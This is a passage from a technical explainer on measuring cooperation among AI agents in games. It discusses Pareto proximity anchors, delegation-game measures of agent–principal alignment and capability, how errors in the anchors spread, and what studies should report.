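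Li and Wellman don't calculate Pareto proximity, but the same tables could supply both anchors. The equilibrium's total would be the Nash anchor, and the highest total of any pair of methods would be the social optimum. The million repetitions would give a range for each. Both anchors would hold only for these 17 methods, because an eighteenth might exploit the equilibrium or reach a higher total.

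*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024) deliberately extends the list of moves, which are prompts that set a tone, such as "calm" or "angry". The method looks for a new prompt that does well against the current equilibrium, adds it to the list and solves the game again. The equilibrium can change each time, so a score based on it needs to be reported with the list of prompts used.

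Population size also affects which model wins, even when the measured payoffs are the same. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* treats five language models as strategies and simulates agents that copy whichever model earns more. When the whole population is one group of six, the model that contributes least wins, because whoever gives less within a group earns more. In a population of 30 that forms groups at random, the model that gives exactly its fair share wins when the risk is moderate or high.

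### Sampling the possible payoffs

If the payoffs are known but the game is hard to solve, a researcher can calculate the payoffs for many combinations of actions and see where the agents' result lies among them. The chart of bidding agents in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* shows this range of possible payoffs. Two agents bid for shares of a resource, and each earns twice its share minus its bid. At the equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. As the bids shrink towards 0, the agents' combined payoff approaches 2. In one round, the agents bid 0.1 and 0.2. If both value the resource equally, they earned about 0.57 and 1.13, for a payoff-based score of 0.3.

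Random sampling works well here because there are only two agents. Of a thousand random pairs of bids between 0 and 1, about five will give a total above 1.9. With ten agents, the chance of a total that high is about 1 in 36 quadrillion, and the best total in a million samples would typically be about 0.9.

Suppose the ten agents each bid 0.09, half of their equilibrium bid. They earn 1.1 points in total, and their true score is 0.5. With the sampled optimum of 0.9, their score would be about −0.3. A search that keeps improving the best combination found so far would estimate the optimum much better than random sampling. Neither method finds the equilibrium, which requires checking whether any agent could gain by changing only its own bid.

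### When agents act for other people

The anchors so far have come from the agents' own payoffs, but agents usually act for someone, and what they pursue may not be what that person wants. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, separate the two problems. A delegation game has one set of strategies and two sets of payoffs: one for the agents, who choose the strategies, and one for their "principals", the people they act for. Four measures describe how well this works:

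- **Individual alignment** compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. In the paper's experiments, each player's payoffs are shifted to average 0 and divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. Alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the two resulting lists, so it is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones.
- **Individual capability** is where an agent's payoff falls between its worst reply to the other agents (0) and its best reply (1).
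- **Collective alignment** is higher the closer each agent's preferences are to the group's total.
- **Collective capability** is the number *δ* for which the agents' welfare reaches *w*<sub>ε</sub> + *δ*(*w*\* − *w*₀). Here *w*\* is the highest possible welfare, *w*₀ is the welfare of the worst equilibrium, and *w*<sub>ε</sub> is the lowest welfare consistent with the agents' individual capabilities.

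If every agent gives its best reply, *w*<sub>ε</sub> equals *w*₀. Collective capability is then 1 minus payoff-based Pareto proximity, with the worst equilibrium as the upper anchor.

In Sourbut and colleagues' example, two self-driving cars each choose the autobahn or a beachfront road. A car gets 6 points for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront, but if both choose the same road, each loses 3 points on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. A car scores higher on the autobahn whatever the other car does, so both take it. If we add the assumption that each passenger has the same preferences with the roads swapped, the formula above gives an individual alignment of only 0.18.

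| Outcome | Cars' total | Passengers' total | Pareto proximity, cars | Pareto proximity, passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take the autobahn | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| They take different roads | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Both take the beachfront | 0 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

If the cars adopted their passengers' preferences but stayed selfish, both would take the beachfront, and the passengers' total would rise from 0 to 6. Cooperation would add the remaining 2 points. So most of the loss is a control problem, which the cars' own score of 1 doesn't show.

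The measures also distinguish incompetence from a failure to cooperate. Two cars that choose at random average a total of 5.5 points, which is a Pareto proximity of 1.25. Each has an individual capability of 0.5, and 5.5 is the lowest total consistent with that, so their collective capability is 0. Their total falls below the equilibrium because of bad individual choices.

Sourbut and colleagues also have a scale that doesn't need an equilibrium. They divide the principals' loss by the gap between "ideal" welfare, which is the total if everyone got their favourite outcome at once, and the total if everyone got their worst. For the passengers these totals are 12 and 0, so the scaled loss is 8/12, or 0.67, when both cars take the autobahn and 2/12, or 0.17, when both take the beachfront.

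Estimating these measures from records of real behaviour is harder. A researcher can estimate alignment by comparing payoffs in the outcomes that occurred, but capability depends on outcomes that didn't occur, and agents that always play the same way may never reveal those. In tests on randomly generated games, Sourbut and colleagues estimated alignment far more accurately than capability, even though they assumed the researcher could watch the agents act both alone and together.

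### How errors in the anchors spread

Suppose a group earns 80 points, and a researcher estimates the optimum at 100 and the equilibrium at 60. The table shows how the score changes if one of these estimates is wrong.

| True optimum | True equilibrium | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0.50 |
| 120 | 60 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.40 |

For small errors, raising the optimum by 1 point raises a score *S* by about (1 − *S*) divided by the gap between the anchors, and raising the equilibrium by 1 point raises it by about *S* divided by the gap. An error in either anchor therefore matters most for groups near that anchor.

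If the errors are independent, the standard error of the score is roughly

√((1 − *S*)²*σ*<sub>O</sub>² + *S*²*σ*<sub>E</sub>² + *σ*<sub>W</sub>²) / gap,

where the three *σ*s are the standard errors of the optimum, the equilibrium and the group's own result. In the example, suppose the group's result has a standard error of 4 points and each anchor has one of 10. The score's standard error is 0.20. A researcher who treated the anchors as exact would report 0.10.

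The errors don't always average out. A search for the optimum can miss better plans, which makes groups that beat the equilibrium look better than they are. Noise has the opposite effect, because the highest of many noisy averages is probably too high. Rerunning the winning plan with fresh simulations removes the bias from noise.

Within one game, a wrong anchor doesn't change the ranking of groups as long as the optimum stays above the equilibrium. It can change a ranking based on several games. Suppose two games both have an optimum of 100 points and an equilibrium of 60. Model X earns 80 points in the first game and 90 in the second, and model Y earns 90 and 78. Their average scores are 0.375 and 0.40, so X is ahead because lower scores are better. If somebody then finds a plan worth 120 points in the second game, its optimum rises to 120, the averages become 0.50 and 0.475, and Y is ahead.

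Better training can change old scores in the same way. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) scales results from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. The best is often an "exploiter", a selfish agent that trains for a billion steps on the test scenario itself. In five scenarios of one game, the first exploiter did no better than an agent that moved at random. The researchers used a different method to train a replacement, which achieved strong results. Any score that used the first exploiter as the top of the scale would have needed recalculating, although the agents being scored hadn't changed.

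### What should a study report?

A study should give both anchors in points, along with the group's raw total, so that others can recalculate the score if someone finds a better anchor. It should also explain how the researchers found the anchors, including which agents or prompts they tried, how long they trained the agents, how many runs they made, and whether they looked for an agent that could gain by deviating. A study that uses a meta-game should report the list of agents as part of the result.

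Scores should not be cut off at 0 and 1. *Beyond the high score* (2025) analyses a Melting Pot contest in which a score above 1 meant that the agents had outperformed the best baseline. In Pareto proximity, the equivalent is a score below 0. If such a score comes from expected payoffs, it proves that the supposed optimum was too low, and rounding it up to 0 would hide the mistake. A score above 1 can be correct, since groups can do worse than an equilibrium.

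Results for each player are necessary because a good total can depend on very unequal roles. In Clean Up, another environment in which Willis and colleagues trained agents, apples grow only if someone cleans the river. After training with shared rewards, one agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so it earned only what the others passed on from their rewards.

The uncertainty should cover both ends of the scale as well as the group's result. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* reports the share of the optimum that each model lost, with intervals from resampling whole games, because players in the same game influence each other. Its optimum is exact, so it needs no interval. When the equilibrium and optimum are estimated, a researcher can resample the runs behind them along with the group's games and recalculate the score each time. If the equilibrium sometimes comes out above the optimum,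 the data can't support a score, and the study should report the totals instead.
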